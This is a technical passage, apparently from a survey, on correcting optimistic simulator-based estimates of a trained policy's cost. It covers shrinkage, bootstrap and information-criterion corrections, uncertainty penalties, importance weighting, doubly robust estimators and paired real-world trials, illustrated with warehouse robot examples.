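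RankCert recommends a policy only if it passes several checks, including having at least a 50 per cent probability of being the best and staying in first place when any one of the model families used to evaluate it is removed. Otherwise it recommends nothing and incurs a small fixed penalty. Over 1,280 trials, this gave a lower average loss than always following one simulator. But it did no better than using a single simulator and making no recommendation when that simulator's results were too uncertain. When the two methods recommended a policy about equally often, the policies they recommended were about equally good. In this experiment, the option to recommend nothing may have mattered more than the number of models used for evaluation.

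## Can the bias be calculated and subtracted, or reduced during training?

Holding data back leaves less for training, and each reuse of the held-out data brings back some of the bias. Several groups have therefore tried training on all the data and then correcting the estimate from the model the policy was trained in. Others change the training so that the policy exploits the model's errors less.

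### Shrinking the estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler describe their Bayesian remedy as disciplined scepticism. Before seeing the simulator's results, the analyst writes down a *prior*, a distribution of the true costs that policies of this kind are likely to have. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with each estimate. If the true costs are normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the simulator's errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the revised estimate is

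m + w(Ĵ(π) − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The noisier the simulator, the smaller w is and the closer the revised estimate stays to m. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*.

Suppose warehouse policies incur 5 points a shift on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator's errors have the same standard deviation. Then w is one half. The lowest of ten estimates averages 2.82 points, within the budget of 4. Shrinkage raises it to 3.91, which is what the chosen policy actually incurs on average.

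The correction still holds after selection because the revised estimate is the average true cost given everything the analyst has seen. The analyst's choice depends only on that same information, so it adds no further bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out this proof and adds that choosing by the revised estimates gives decisions at least as good, on average, as choosing by the original ones. The choice changes only if some estimates are noisier than others. With the same prior, an estimate of 2 points with an error of 2 becomes 4.4, while an estimate of 3.5 with an error of 0.5 becomes 3.8, so the analyst chooses the second option for its lower revised cost.

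Statisticians often treat shrinkage as a way to accept some bias in return for less noise. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) argues that anyone who looks only at the striking results needs shrinkage to reduce bias. It also warns that the Bayesian approach relies on a correct prior. In the warehouse example, a wrong prior has these effects:

| Analyst's method | Reported cost | True cost of the chosen policy |
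|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 2.82 | 3.91 |
| Correct prior | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Prior with twice the true spread | 3.26 | 3.91 |
| Prior mean of 5 when the true mean is 6 | 4.41 | 4.91 |

Even a poor prior helps, but only the correct one removes the bias. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. A partial answer is to use the estimates themselves to help set the prior mean. If ten policies have an average estimate of 6, the analyst has reason to doubt a prior mean of 5.

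Companies that run many experiments can learn the prior from past ones. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues did this at Meta (*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, 2026). In their simulations, ordinary shrinkage with the correct prior was unbiased after selection. When the true effects had much heavier tails than the prior, it did worse than no shrinkage, because it shrank the estimates of the few effects that really were large. Their hybrid method replaces τ² in the formula with a quarter of (Ĵ(π) − m)² + τ², so it barely changes extreme estimates.

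Ordinary shrinkage and a hybrid method were tested on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. On average, ordinary shrinkage brought the first result 12 per cent closer to the repeat, and the hybrid brought it 21 per cent closer.

The hybrid could be dangerous for a policy trained in a simulator. With τ and σ both equal to 1, it raises an estimate that is 10 points below the prior mean by only 0.4 points, while the ordinary formula raises it by 5. The smaller correction is reasonable if extreme estimates usually come from extreme effects, as they apparently did at Meta. But in a learned simulator, an extremely low cost may well come from an error that the policy learned to exploit during training, like the fireballs that never formed in Doom.

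Neither version corrects an error that all the policies share. If the simulator puts every cost 2 points too low and w is one half, the revised estimates are still 1 point too low. An operator also needs a record of how earlier policies scored both in the simulator and on the warehouse floor, to learn how large the simulator's errors are. Few warehouses will have such a record, especially for policies as heavily optimised as the new one.

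### Estimating the bias from resampled logs

Kajino and colleagues estimate the reusing bias by re-enacting it. They use the *bootstrap*, in which the data at hand play the part of reality and random resamples of them play the part of the data. For a warehouse with N records, the procedure would be:

1. Draw N records from the logs at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
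2. Fit a new simulator to this resample and train a new policy in it.
3. Compute the new policy's cost in its own simulator and in the simulator fitted to the original logs.
4. Subtract the first cost from the second.
5. Repeat all this M times, average the differences, and add the average to the original own-model estimate.

Kajino and colleagues used M = 20, which means twenty more rounds of fitting and training. For a large simulator, these would take a lot of computation, though they can run in parallel.

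The bootstrap's estimate of the reusing bias is itself biased, by an amount that provably shrinks like 1/N². As before, the reusing bias is about (A + ½B)/N, where A comes from the policy and the model depending on the same records, and B from the curvature of the estimate. The bootstrap computes A + ½B for the logs instead of the data source. If A + ½B changes smoothly with the data, its values for the logs and the source differ on average by an amount of order 1/N, and dividing by N makes the difference in the bias of order 1/N².

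A split estimates the bias as the policy's cost in the held-out model minus its cost in the training model. The error of this estimate shrinks only like 1/N, the same rate as the bias. With two equal halves, the training model has a bias of (A + ½B)/(N/2). The held-out model, also built from N/2 records, has a curvature bias of ½B/(N/2). Subtracting this leaves an average estimate of 2A/N. If the policy doesn't depend on the data, A is zero and so is the average estimate, although a bias of ½B/N remains.

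This objection to held-out evaluation is weaker than it sounds. In the mail-order data, the curvature bias of an evaluation model was small compared with its random error, and a split doesn't need the smoothness that the bootstrap's proof relies on. Without that smoothness, the bootstrap can badly underestimate the bias. For the ten equally dangerous routes with five trips each, resampling the trips along each route gives an average bias estimate of about 0.07, while the true bias is 0.196. A route with a clean record also has a clean record in every resample, so the bootstrap treats it as truly safe.

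Kajino and colleagues tested their method on the design of molecules that act on CCR5, a receptor on immune cells. They used a predictor trained on a large chemical database as the ground truth instead of real measurements. They generated data sets of 64 to 8,192 molecules with a random policy, fitted a small neural network to each, and trained an agent to choose a chemical reaction that would produce an active molecule. To measure the two parts of the bias separately, they used a network fitted to 100,000 further molecules to approximate the ideal fit.

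With 128 molecules, the misspecification bias was about twice the reusing bias, so even a perfect correction of the reusing bias would have left about two thirds of the gap. With 1,000 molecules, the bootstrap brought the estimate closer to the truth, though it underestimated the reusing bias. The trained policies were similar regardless of the sample, so Kajino and colleagues attribute most of the reusing bias in this experiment to the predictor's limited data and little of it to the policy's use of the same sample. The experiment therefore did little to test the part of the bias that comes from searching for a policy.

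The bootstrap can't correct misspecification, because it treats the original simulator as the truth and every resampled simulator belongs to the same family. If none of them can represent pedestrians, the canteen route looks safe in all of them.

### A formula instead of repeated training

For some problems, calculus can replace the repeated training. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, consider decisions whose cost the analyst can recompute for every record. Let θ̂ stand for the numbers that define the chosen decision and h(θ̂; i) for its cost on record i. Their corrected cost is

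(1/N) × Σ h(θ̂; i) − (1/N²) × Σ gᵢ·vᵢ,

where both sums run over all N records. Here gᵢ is the rate at which the cost on record i changes with θ. The *influence* vᵢ measures how θ̂ moves when record i gets more weight. If a record pulls the decision towards a lower cost for itself, gᵢ·vᵢ is negative and the correction raises the estimate.

Suppose an idle robot waits in an aisle, and its penalty is the squared distance to the next call. The call positions have a variance of 100 square metres, and the engineers have recorded 50 calls. They place the robot at the average recorded position. The average penalty is 98 on the recorded calls but 102 on new ones. Adding a correction of 2 × 98/50, or 3.9, raises the estimate to 101.9 without a second optimisation.

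The criterion generalises the Akaike information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. Iyengar and colleagues prove that its remaining bias shrinks faster than 1/N, and that in large samples it agrees with cross-validation that leaves out one record at a time. The proof assumes that the decision responds smoothly to the data and that the average cost varies smoothly with the decision.

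They tried it on 6,498 wines, predicting quality scores from chemical measurements. The cost was the squared prediction error above a threshold, multiplied here by 100.

| Model and number of training wines | On the training data | Criterion | Five-fold cross-validation | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 13 parameters, 650 wines | 34.5 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 36.8 |
| Quadratic, 92 parameters, 650 wines | 24.2 | 41.0 | 83.8 | 62.0 |
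| Quadratic, 92 parameters, 1,950 wines | 28.2 | 35.5 | 40.7 | 38.1 |
| Neural network, 185 parameters, 1,950 wines | 27.2 | 34.3 | 39.7 | 37.1 |

For the linear model, the criterion was almost exactly right. For the larger models, it corrected too little because it covers only the first-order part of the bias. Cross-validation overstated the cost for these models. For the neural network, the criterion took 3 minutes and cross-validation took 14.

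A network with 185 parameters is tiny compared with a robot's policy. A more basic problem is that the engineers can't work out how well a new policy would have done on a recorded warehouse shift, because the other robots and the people would have moved differently. They can work out how well any waiting point would have done on a recorded call, because the robot's position didn't affect where the call came from. The criterion therefore suits problems in which the decision doesn't change the recorded events, and it can't assess situations that only the new policy would create.

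### Adding noise to measure the bias

Ito, Yabe and Fujimaki (2018), in *Unbiased Objective Estimation in Predictive Optimization*, found the bias from the way the lowest estimate responds to extra noise. Imagine multiplying all the errors in the fitted parameters by a factor γ, and let φ(γ) be the average of the lowest estimated cost. With γ = 0 there is no error, and φ(0) is the true cost of the best option. The actual data correspond to γ = 1. Ito and colleagues prove that

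average true cost of the chosen option = φ(1) − φ′(1),

where φ′(1) is the slope of φ at γ = 1. More noise makes the lowest estimate lower, so the slope is negative and subtracting it raises the estimate.

If ten policies each have a true cost of 5 points, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the lowest estimate averages 3.46. If the errors were 10 per cent larger, it would average 3.31, a fall of 0.154. Dividing this change by 0.1 gives a slope of −1.54. Subtracting this slope from 3.46 gives 5, the true cost.

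Analysts can't see the errors, but they can enlarge them by refitting the parameters to a random subset of the data. Using 83 per cent of the records makes the errors about 10 per cent larger. For many standard estimators, analysts can instead add artificial noise of the right size to the fitted parameters. Either way, they repeat the optimisation many times and average the results. Smaller increases in noise make the estimate less biased but more variable, because the method divides a small difference by a small number.

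In a simulated investment problem with 50 assets and only 20 observations, the method removed almost all the bias on average. Ito and colleagues then applied it to the prices of 50 beers in a Tokyo supermarket, with 1,063 days of sales data. (Profit is a reward, so the uncorrected estimate is too high.)

| | Daily gross profit (yen) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Actual prices | 106,348 | |
| Optimised prices, own-model estimate | 490,502 | +361% |
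| Optimised prices, corrected estimate | 124,477 | +17% |

The correction removed 95 per cent of the predicted gain. Investors often halve the estimated performance of a trading strategy, but halving this estimate would still have left a gain of 131 per cent. The corrected gain of 17 per cent is far more believable, but the supermarket never tried the prices, so nobody knows whether it is right. The method also gives no confidence interval, which a shopkeeper would want with a correction this large.

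The proof requires unbiased parameter estimates and an objective that is linear in them. The objective is not linear when a simulator multiplies its transition probabilities over hundreds of steps. If the demand model has the wrong form, adding noise to its coefficients won't reveal the error.

*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021) uses a related correction based on how the optimal value changes with the variance of the noise. The correction is meant for problems with many decisions and little data about each. Its error bounds hold for all the policies being considered at once, so analysts can also use the corrected values to choose between them.

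### Charging the policy for uncertainty

Correcting the estimate after training does not change the policy. If the search has settled on half-metre passes, a less biased estimate can only show that they were a bad choice. Many engineers therefore add a penalty u(s, a) during training to the predicted cost of each action a in each situation s, and make the penalty larger where they trust the simulator less.

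With a large enough penalty, the own-model estimate becomes an upper bound. Let d(s, a) be the amount by which the simulator understates the average future cost after action a in situation s. By the identity behind the simulation lemma, the gap is the discounted sum of these errors along the policy's simulated path. If the simulator has the immediate costs right, it is enough that

u(s, a) ≥ γ·d(s, a)

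for every situation and action. The penalties then add up to at least the gap, for every policy at once, and the search can do no harm. (If the simulator also gets immediate costs wrong, the penalty must cover that error too.)

A useless penalty can easily meet this condition. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.99, where the simulator misplaced half a per cent of the probability, a penalty of 0.495 per step would always be enough. But it would add 49.5 to the cost of every policy and leave their ranking unchanged. A useful penalty has to be small where the simulator is right and large where it is wrong, so the engineers need to know where it is wrong.

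Two methods from 2020 made such penalties standard in offline reinforcement learning. MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, has a guarantee of this kind for any penalty that covers the model's error. Its practical version lacks that guarantee and bases the penalty on the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next situation. MOReL, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, ends a simulated run with a heavy penalty as soon as the predictions of the networks in an ensemble differ by more than a set amount.

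Like ME-TRPO's stopping rule, the penalty is weak against errors that the networks share. If they all wrongly predict that half-metre passes are safe, they barely disagree, so the penalty is close to zero. More data can make this worse by reducing the disagreement without reducing the shared error.

Searching for the lowest penalised estimate also favours policies whose penalty is too small. If policies have equal true costs and independent normal errors, and two standard deviations are added to each estimate, the penalised estimate is an upper bound on the true cost for 98 per cent of policies fixed in advance. For the policy with the lowest penalised estimate, it is an upper bound 79 per cent of the time when there are ten policies, and only 10 per cent of the time when there are a hundred.

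Even so, a penalty can greatly improve the choice of policy. In the earlier example, the safest route had 100 logged trips and nine more dangerous routes had five each, and the engineers nearly always chose a dangerous route with no recorded crashes. Suppose they add 0.5/√n to the estimated crash rate of a route with n trips, which is the largest standard error that estimate can have. A route with five trips and no crashes now has a penalized estimate of 0.22. The safest route has one of about 0.15, and the engineers choose it 99 per cent of the time. A penalty based on the spread of the recorded outcomes would have failed, because it would be zero for a route with five crash-free trips.

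### Is pessimism necessary?

Researchers have recently questioned whether training needs such penalties. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) treat an ensemble as a sample of the worlds consistent with the data. They train a policy to do well on average across these worlds and to adapt to whichever one it seems to be in. Their method has no penalty for uncertainty, yet it generally matched or beat the leading pessimistic methods on standard benchmarks, with simulated runs of up to several hundred steps. They argue that pessimism does worst when the logs come from a poor policy, because it keeps the new policy close to bad behaviour.

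Robotics developers still use penalties, with modest results. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues described earlier, most of the improvement came without the penalty for doubtful video.

This debate is mostly about how well the policies perform, but an operator with a cost budget also needs to know whether a policy will stay within it. Averaging over plausible worlds applies Smith and Winkler's remedy to a whole simulator. The resulting estimate is right on average if the ensemble represents the analyst's uncertainty correctly, but it can be far too low if every network in the ensemble leaves out the same danger. A pessimistic estimate has the same weakness when its penalty comes from the same ensemble. There is a stronger case for pessimism where a single collision is far worse than a slow delivery, because its mistakes then tend to be the less harmful ones.

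### Preparing for the worst plausible simulator

*Robust optimisation* replaces the penalty with a set of simulators that the data don't rule out. Training searches for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost across the set. If one of the simulators matches reality, this worst-case cost is an upper bound on the true cost, whichever policy the search picks. If the set contains such a simulator with 95 per cent probability, the bound holds with at least that probability, however long the search runs. COptiDICE's pessimistic cost estimate uses a related idea.

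The bound is loose when data are scarce. To cover all ten routes at once with 95 per cent confidence, the set must include crash probabilities of up to 0.65 for a route with five clean trips. That bound is correct but unhelpful if the true probability is 0.2.

Smaller sets can still improve the decision. Iyengar and colleagues simulated an investor with 20 assets and 100 observations, and found that a little robustness gave better portfolios than none, while larger amounts did not. The chosen portfolio's average cost on the original data still underestimated its true cost, so they needed their correction to estimate it properly. Engineers who use robustness only to train a better policy likewise can't assume that its ordinary simulated cost is unbiased. If every simulator in the set lacks pedestrians, the set doesn't include the real warehouse, however large it is.

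### Staying close to the logged behaviour

Keeping the new policy near the old one addresses misspecification directly, because the simulator then has to predict only the kinds of situations it learned from. Kajino and colleagues did this with *behaviour cloning*, a term in the training objective that rewards the agent for choosing the actions in the data. As they gave this term more weight, both the misspecification bias and the true quality of the molecules tended to fall. They leave the choice of weight to the user, who may care more about an accurate estimate or about a better molecule.

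They also tried reweighting the data to make the predictor most accurate on the molecules the agent proposes, but this helped little. Combining the predictor with importance weighting made the estimate significantly worse, apparently because the weights were hard to estimate.

Applying the new policy to only a random share of cases reduces the real gain in the same proportion as the error. Suppose each trip is a separate decision, and the operator applies the new rule to a random tenth of the trips. The error in the estimated average cost falls to a tenth, but so does the real saving, so the simulator overstates the saving by the same percentage as before. It is better to depart from the old policy only where the evidence for a saving is strong.

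### Training for a gain that a test can confirm

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, do this by taking the later evaluation into account during training. They assume that the old policy chose its actions partly at random and that importance weighting on held-out data will decide whether the new one is better. For each candidate policy, they use a fitted model to predict the improvement τ(π) and the standard error s(π) that the evaluation will have. Instead of maximising τ(π) alone, they find the policies that offer the best trade-offs between τ(π) and the *z-score*,

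z = τ(π)/s(π),

which measures how clearly the improvement will stand out from the noise.

A policy that differs greatly from the old one has a large standard error, because few logged decisions match what it would have done. The policies with high z-scores therefore stay partly random. They move furthest from the old policy where the model predicts a large difference between actions and little noise, so they mostly drop bad actions and do less to single out the best one.

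Bastani and colleagues tested the method on an American trial in which a pharmacy chain sent about 680,000 patients one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. They fitted random forests to about 475,000 of the patients and kept about 203,000 for evaluation. (Vaccination is a reward, and the increases are relative to a rate of about 26 per cent.)

| Policy | Increase on held-out patients | Significant? | Overlap with the random assignment |
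|---|---|---|---|
| Message with the best prediction for each patient | 3.5% | no | 0.045 |
| Inference-aware | about 3.5% | at the 95% level | 0.074 |
| Inference-aware, more cautious | about half as much | at the 99% level | 0.361 |

The model had predicted a 20 per cent increase for the policy in the first row. An overlap of 0.045 means only about 9,000 of the held-out patients happened to receive the message this policy would have sent them, so its evaluation was very noisy. The two inference-aware policies seem to have been assigned their labels using the same held-out patients, and if so, their significance levels are a little too favourable. In a separate simulation of refugee placement where no assignment could help, the method correctly found no significant improvement.

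Inference-aware training doesn't correct the own-model estimate. The model's predictions for the new policies were still highly optimistic, and only the held-out outcomes showed how much of the gain was real. Because the method relies on importance weighting, it also doesn't work for a warehouse whose robots have always followed fixed rules.

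## What evidence from outside the model can check the estimate?

Models fitted to the same logs can all leave out the same danger. Two kinds of evidence don't depend on a model of the warehouse: recorded outcomes of actions the new policy would also have taken, and trials of the new policy on the real floor.

### Reweighting the logged episodes

Importance weighting gives each held-out episode a weight w, which is how many times likelier the new policy π makes the recorded actions than the old policy π₀ did:

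w = π(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/π₀(a₂|s₂) × … × π(aₖ|sₖ)/π₀(aₖ|sₖ).

π(a|s) is the probability that π takes action a in situation s. The estimated cost is the average of w × C over the held-out episodes, where C is an episode's recorded cost.

The method needs no simulator. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the world's probabilities for what follows them. The world's probabilities are unknown, but they are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The engineers need to know only how likely the old policy was to take each action. If the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one would take, the estimate is unbiased, however complicated the warehouse is.

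The weighted estimate can be very noisy. Suppose a robot meets ten blocked aisles in an episode. The old policy tossed a coin each time to decide whether to wait or go round, and the new policy always waits. On average, only one episode in 1,024 matches the new policy at every aisle. That episode gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and all the others get a weight of zero. If the new policy loses 5 points in every episode and there are 1,024 held-out episodes, the estimated loss is correct on average, but it has a 37 per cent chance of being zero, a 37 per cent chance of being 5, and a 26 per cent chance of being 10 or more.

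The table shows how the weight of a matching episode grows with the number of steps and the distance between the policies. This weight is also the average number of logged episodes per match.

| Old policy's probability of the new policy's action | Weight after 10 steps | Weight after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | about 38,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ |

A common improvement weights each step's reward using only the actions up to that step, since later actions can't affect it. Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the variance still easily grows exponentially with the number of steps.

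Analysts often *clip* the weights, replacing any above a ceiling with the ceiling. Clipping is risky for a safety estimate because costs are never negative, so smaller weights can only lower the weighted average. One recommended ceiling is the square root of the number of episodes, which gives 32 here. With that ceiling, the estimate in the coin-toss example would average 0.16 points instead of 5.

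The episodes must also have played no part in choosing the policy. A search over all 1,024 fixed sequences of waiting and going round would almost certainly find one that no logged episode matches, and its estimated cost would be zero.

### Correcting the model with its own errors

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's estimate and adds a weighted correction. For a single decision, such as the choice of a route, it is

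Ĵ(π) + the average of w × (recorded cost − predicted cost) over the held-out records.

On the canteen route, the model predicts a crash probability of 0.05, but the true probability is 0.3. The old policy chose this route at random for a tenth of its trips, and the new policy always takes it, so canteen trips have a weight of 10 and other trips a weight of zero. On canteen trips, the recorded crash rate exceeds the prediction by 0.25 on average. The correction therefore averages 0.1 × 10 × 0.25 = 0.25, which brings the estimate to the true 0.3.

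If nobody had recorded how the old policy chose, and the engineers wrongly believed it took the canteen route a fifth of the time, they would use a weight of 5.

| Model's prediction | Average estimate with the correct weight, 10 | Average estimate with the wrong weight, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| 0.30 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the model is right. If both are wrong, the remaining bias is the product of the two errors. Here the weight is half what it should be and the model is 0.25 too low, so the estimate is 0.125 too low. Clipping the weights also makes them wrong, so it can cause the same kind of bias when the model is wrong.

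For longer episodes, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step. They compare the model's prediction before the step with the recorded cost of the step plus the model's prediction for the rest of the episode, and weight the difference by the actions so far. In the coin-toss example, about 512 of the 1,024 episodes contribute to the correction for the first step, 256 for the second, and one for the tenth. If no episode matches for all ten steps, the estimate for the last step comes from the model alone. The result then looks more sensible than an estimate of zero, even though its last step has not been checked against any recorded episode.

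Jiang and Li require that neither the policy nor the model depend on the records used for the correction. In the example of the ten equally dangerous routes, the chosen route had no crashes in its five training trips, so the model predicts none. If the correction is computed from those same trips, the recorded and predicted crashes match, so the correction is zero and the reported crash probability stays at zero. If it is computed from fresh trips, it averages 0.2. The policy and the model may still share data with each other. With correct weights, a correction from held-out records can therefore remove the optimizer's curse even when the estimate comes from the model the policy was trained in, without a second simulator.

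A good model also reduces the noise, but only the part that comes from the old policy's random choices. With 1,000 held-out trips, adding a perfect model to the weighting lowers the standard error for the canteen route only from 0.054 to 0.046, because whether a particular trip ends in a crash is still mostly chance.

*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) avoids the long product of ratios. Like COptiDICE, it estimates how much more often each situation occurs under the new policy than in the logs. Its result is accurate if either this ratio or the model's estimate of future cost is accurate. But the ratio must also be learned from the logs, so it may be wrong.

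In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) combine weighting with a learned simulator. They fit the simulator to half of the logs and run the new policy in it. They use the other half to compute a correction, the weighted recorded return minus the simulated return from the same starting situations. They then swap the halves and average the two results. In tests on inventory control, robots and medical treatment, the resulting confidence intervals covered the true values and were no wider than those from real data alone.

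The guarantee holds only as the data grows without limit, and it does not account for the bias from clipping. The simulator's average cancels out of this formula, so even a perfect simulator would not correct the error from wrong weights. If engineers trained the policy on the same logs, neither half is independent of it.

### A precise wrong figure and a noisy right one

Suppose the model estimates a cost of 3 points a shift with a standard error of 0.2, the true cost is 5 and the budget is 4. An importance-weighted estimate from held-out shifts is right on average but has a standard error of 3. A typical weighted estimate of 5 has a 95 per cent interval from zero to about 11, which includes the model's estimate, the budget and the true cost. The operator would need about nine times as many held-out shifts to exclude the model's estimate.

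Pooling the two estimates makes little difference. The standard method of weighting each by its precision gives 3.01 here, because the standard error of 0.2 does not include the model's bias. The doubly robust estimate removes the bias, but the correction brings back most of the noise.

This is why Bastani and colleagues worry most about medium-sized data sets. With little data, the model is visibly unstable and few people would trust it, while with a lot of data, the weighted estimate is precise enough to show whether the model's estimate is right. With a medium-sized data set, an operator should not treat the check's failure to refute the model as support for it.

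A better estimator can't remove all the noise. Jiang and Li prove a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate when the analyst assumes only that the possible actions and outcomes are finite. Their own estimator reaches this limit in some cases. Further assumptions would lower the limit, but the estimate's credibility would then depend on theirs.

Noisy checks can still help choose between estimation methods. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, repeatedly split the logs in two, compute each candidate estimate on one part and compare it with an unbiased estimate from the other. They keep the method with the smallest average squared difference. On nine real data sets, this procedure chose more accurately than earlier techniques, but the tests covered only single decisions. Using more splits averages out the randomness in how the logs are divided,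 but it can't make up for events missing from the logs, such as a collision that nobody recorded.

### A few supervised trials

Running the new policy on real robots removes the need for weights, and it is the only option when the old robots followed fixed rules. The operator might start with a few robots, with staff ready to stop them. If staff stop a robot just before a collision, the trial should count as a collision, or the policy will look safer than it is. The trials also have to resemble normal operation, because twenty quiet Sunday shifts are little evidence of how the policy will perform on a busy Monday in December.

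A small number of real trials gives a wide confidence interval. With 30 trials and a yes-or-no outcome, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent interval that extends 25 percentage points either side of the observed rate. Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, so several groups have looked for ways to combine them with real trials without introducing the simulator's bias.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair each real trial with a simulated one that has the same starting conditions. Their method, SureSim, estimates

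the average of all simulated costs + the average of (real cost − simulated cost) over the pairs.

If 10,000 simulated shifts average 3.0 points, and 50 real shifts average 1.7 points more than simulations of the same shifts, the estimate is 3.0 + 1.7 = 4.7. This has the form of the doubly robust estimator with every weight equal to one. If the real conditions are drawn at random from those the policy will face, the interval around the estimate is valid for any number of trials, however biased the simulator is.

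They tested it on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using a physics simulator and 60 paired trials.

| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

More simulations help only up to a point, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of real trials. A formula from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, shows the limit. With n pairs, k further simulations and a correlation of ρ, the best scaled correction multiplies the variance by

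1 − ρ² × k/(k + n).

Even with unlimited simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between simulated and real outcomes reduces the number of real trials needed by at most 25 per cent, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by at most 81 per cent. To achieve these reductions, the simulator has to predict which trials will go badly, not just the average outcome.

Exact pairs are often impossible, since nobody can replay a busy shift with the same people in the same places. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network on simulations, older policies and other sites to predict the real outcome from a trial's conditions, then corrects the network's average prediction using real trials that were not in its training data. The estimate is unbiased even if the network predicts poorly, and its variance was up to 38.4 per cent lower in tests on driving and robot arms.

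The correction must come from trials of the new policy, because a correction measured on the old policy would miss the model errors that training exploited.

The outside evidence also has to cover the right mix of tasks, because a simulator's bias varies. In 600 paired runs, the video simulator in *WALL-SS* (2026) overstated success by only 2.8 percentage points overall, but by 12 points at the step where the robot inserts one part into another. Bias also differs between simulators, so no standard allowance would suit them all. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that two learned simulators made tasks look easier than they were, while the simulators in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) tended to underestimate success before fine-tuning.

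### Using simulators only to place bets

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, keep simulated results out of the evidence altogether. For every possible crash rate m, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against m before each real trial. The trial multiplies the money by

1 + λ(y − m),

where y is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size and direction of the bet. If m is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. The method discards every m whose gambler has reached 20 and reports the range of those that remain as a 95 per cent interval.

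A collection of simulators determines λ, and those that have best predicted the real trials so far have the most influence. Bad simulators lead to bad bets, which widen the interval, but it is still valid. The operator may also look at the results after every trial and stop at any point, which would invalidate most other tests.

With up to ten real trials, the intervals were about 10 per cent narrower than those from other methods that keep their guarantee, and with up to 30 they were 32 per cent narrower. The tests included artificial data, a humanoid robot and recorded trials of two other robots.

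### What trials can establish about rare harms

However well the gambler bets, the test still needs a minimum number of clean trips. Against a crash rate of 0.1, the largest possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1/0.9 after each clean trip, so reaching 20 units takes at least 29 clean trips. The earlier test needed the same number without any simulator. Ruling out a collision rate of one shift in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean shifts.

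Thirty clean shifts show only that the collision rate is below 9.5 per cent. At 100 points per collision, collisions could still use up to 9.5 points a shift, more than twice the budget. It takes 74 clean shifts to bring that limit below four points, and emergency stops also use part of the budget.

Paired simulations help least with rare collisions. A simulator can rarely predict which shift in 1,000 will end in a collision, so simulated and real outcomes are only weakly correlated. If the simulator omits that kind of collision, 30 paired shifts have only a 3 per cent chance of revealing the omission. *Sim2Val* therefore excludes extreme outcomes and known failure modes from its scope and recommends testing them separately.

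One such test stages the danger more often than it normally occurs and reweights the results. Suppose someone steps out at a blind corner in 1 per cent of shifts, and the operator stages this with a dummy in half of the trials. Each staged trial has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each ordinary one a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. In 50 trials, the operator sees how the robot reacts to the dummy 25 times, whereas ordinary testing would probably have shown its reaction to a person stepping out once or not at all.

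*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) selects trials to stage using a learned model that predicts where failures are likely. Because the episodes were weighted unevenly, 50 real ones gave only as much information about the overall failure rate as about 12 equally weighted ones. The same learned model also guided training, so a danger it fails to predict may be rare in both training and the tests. Staged trials can measure only the dangers they include, whether a person or a model selects the trials.
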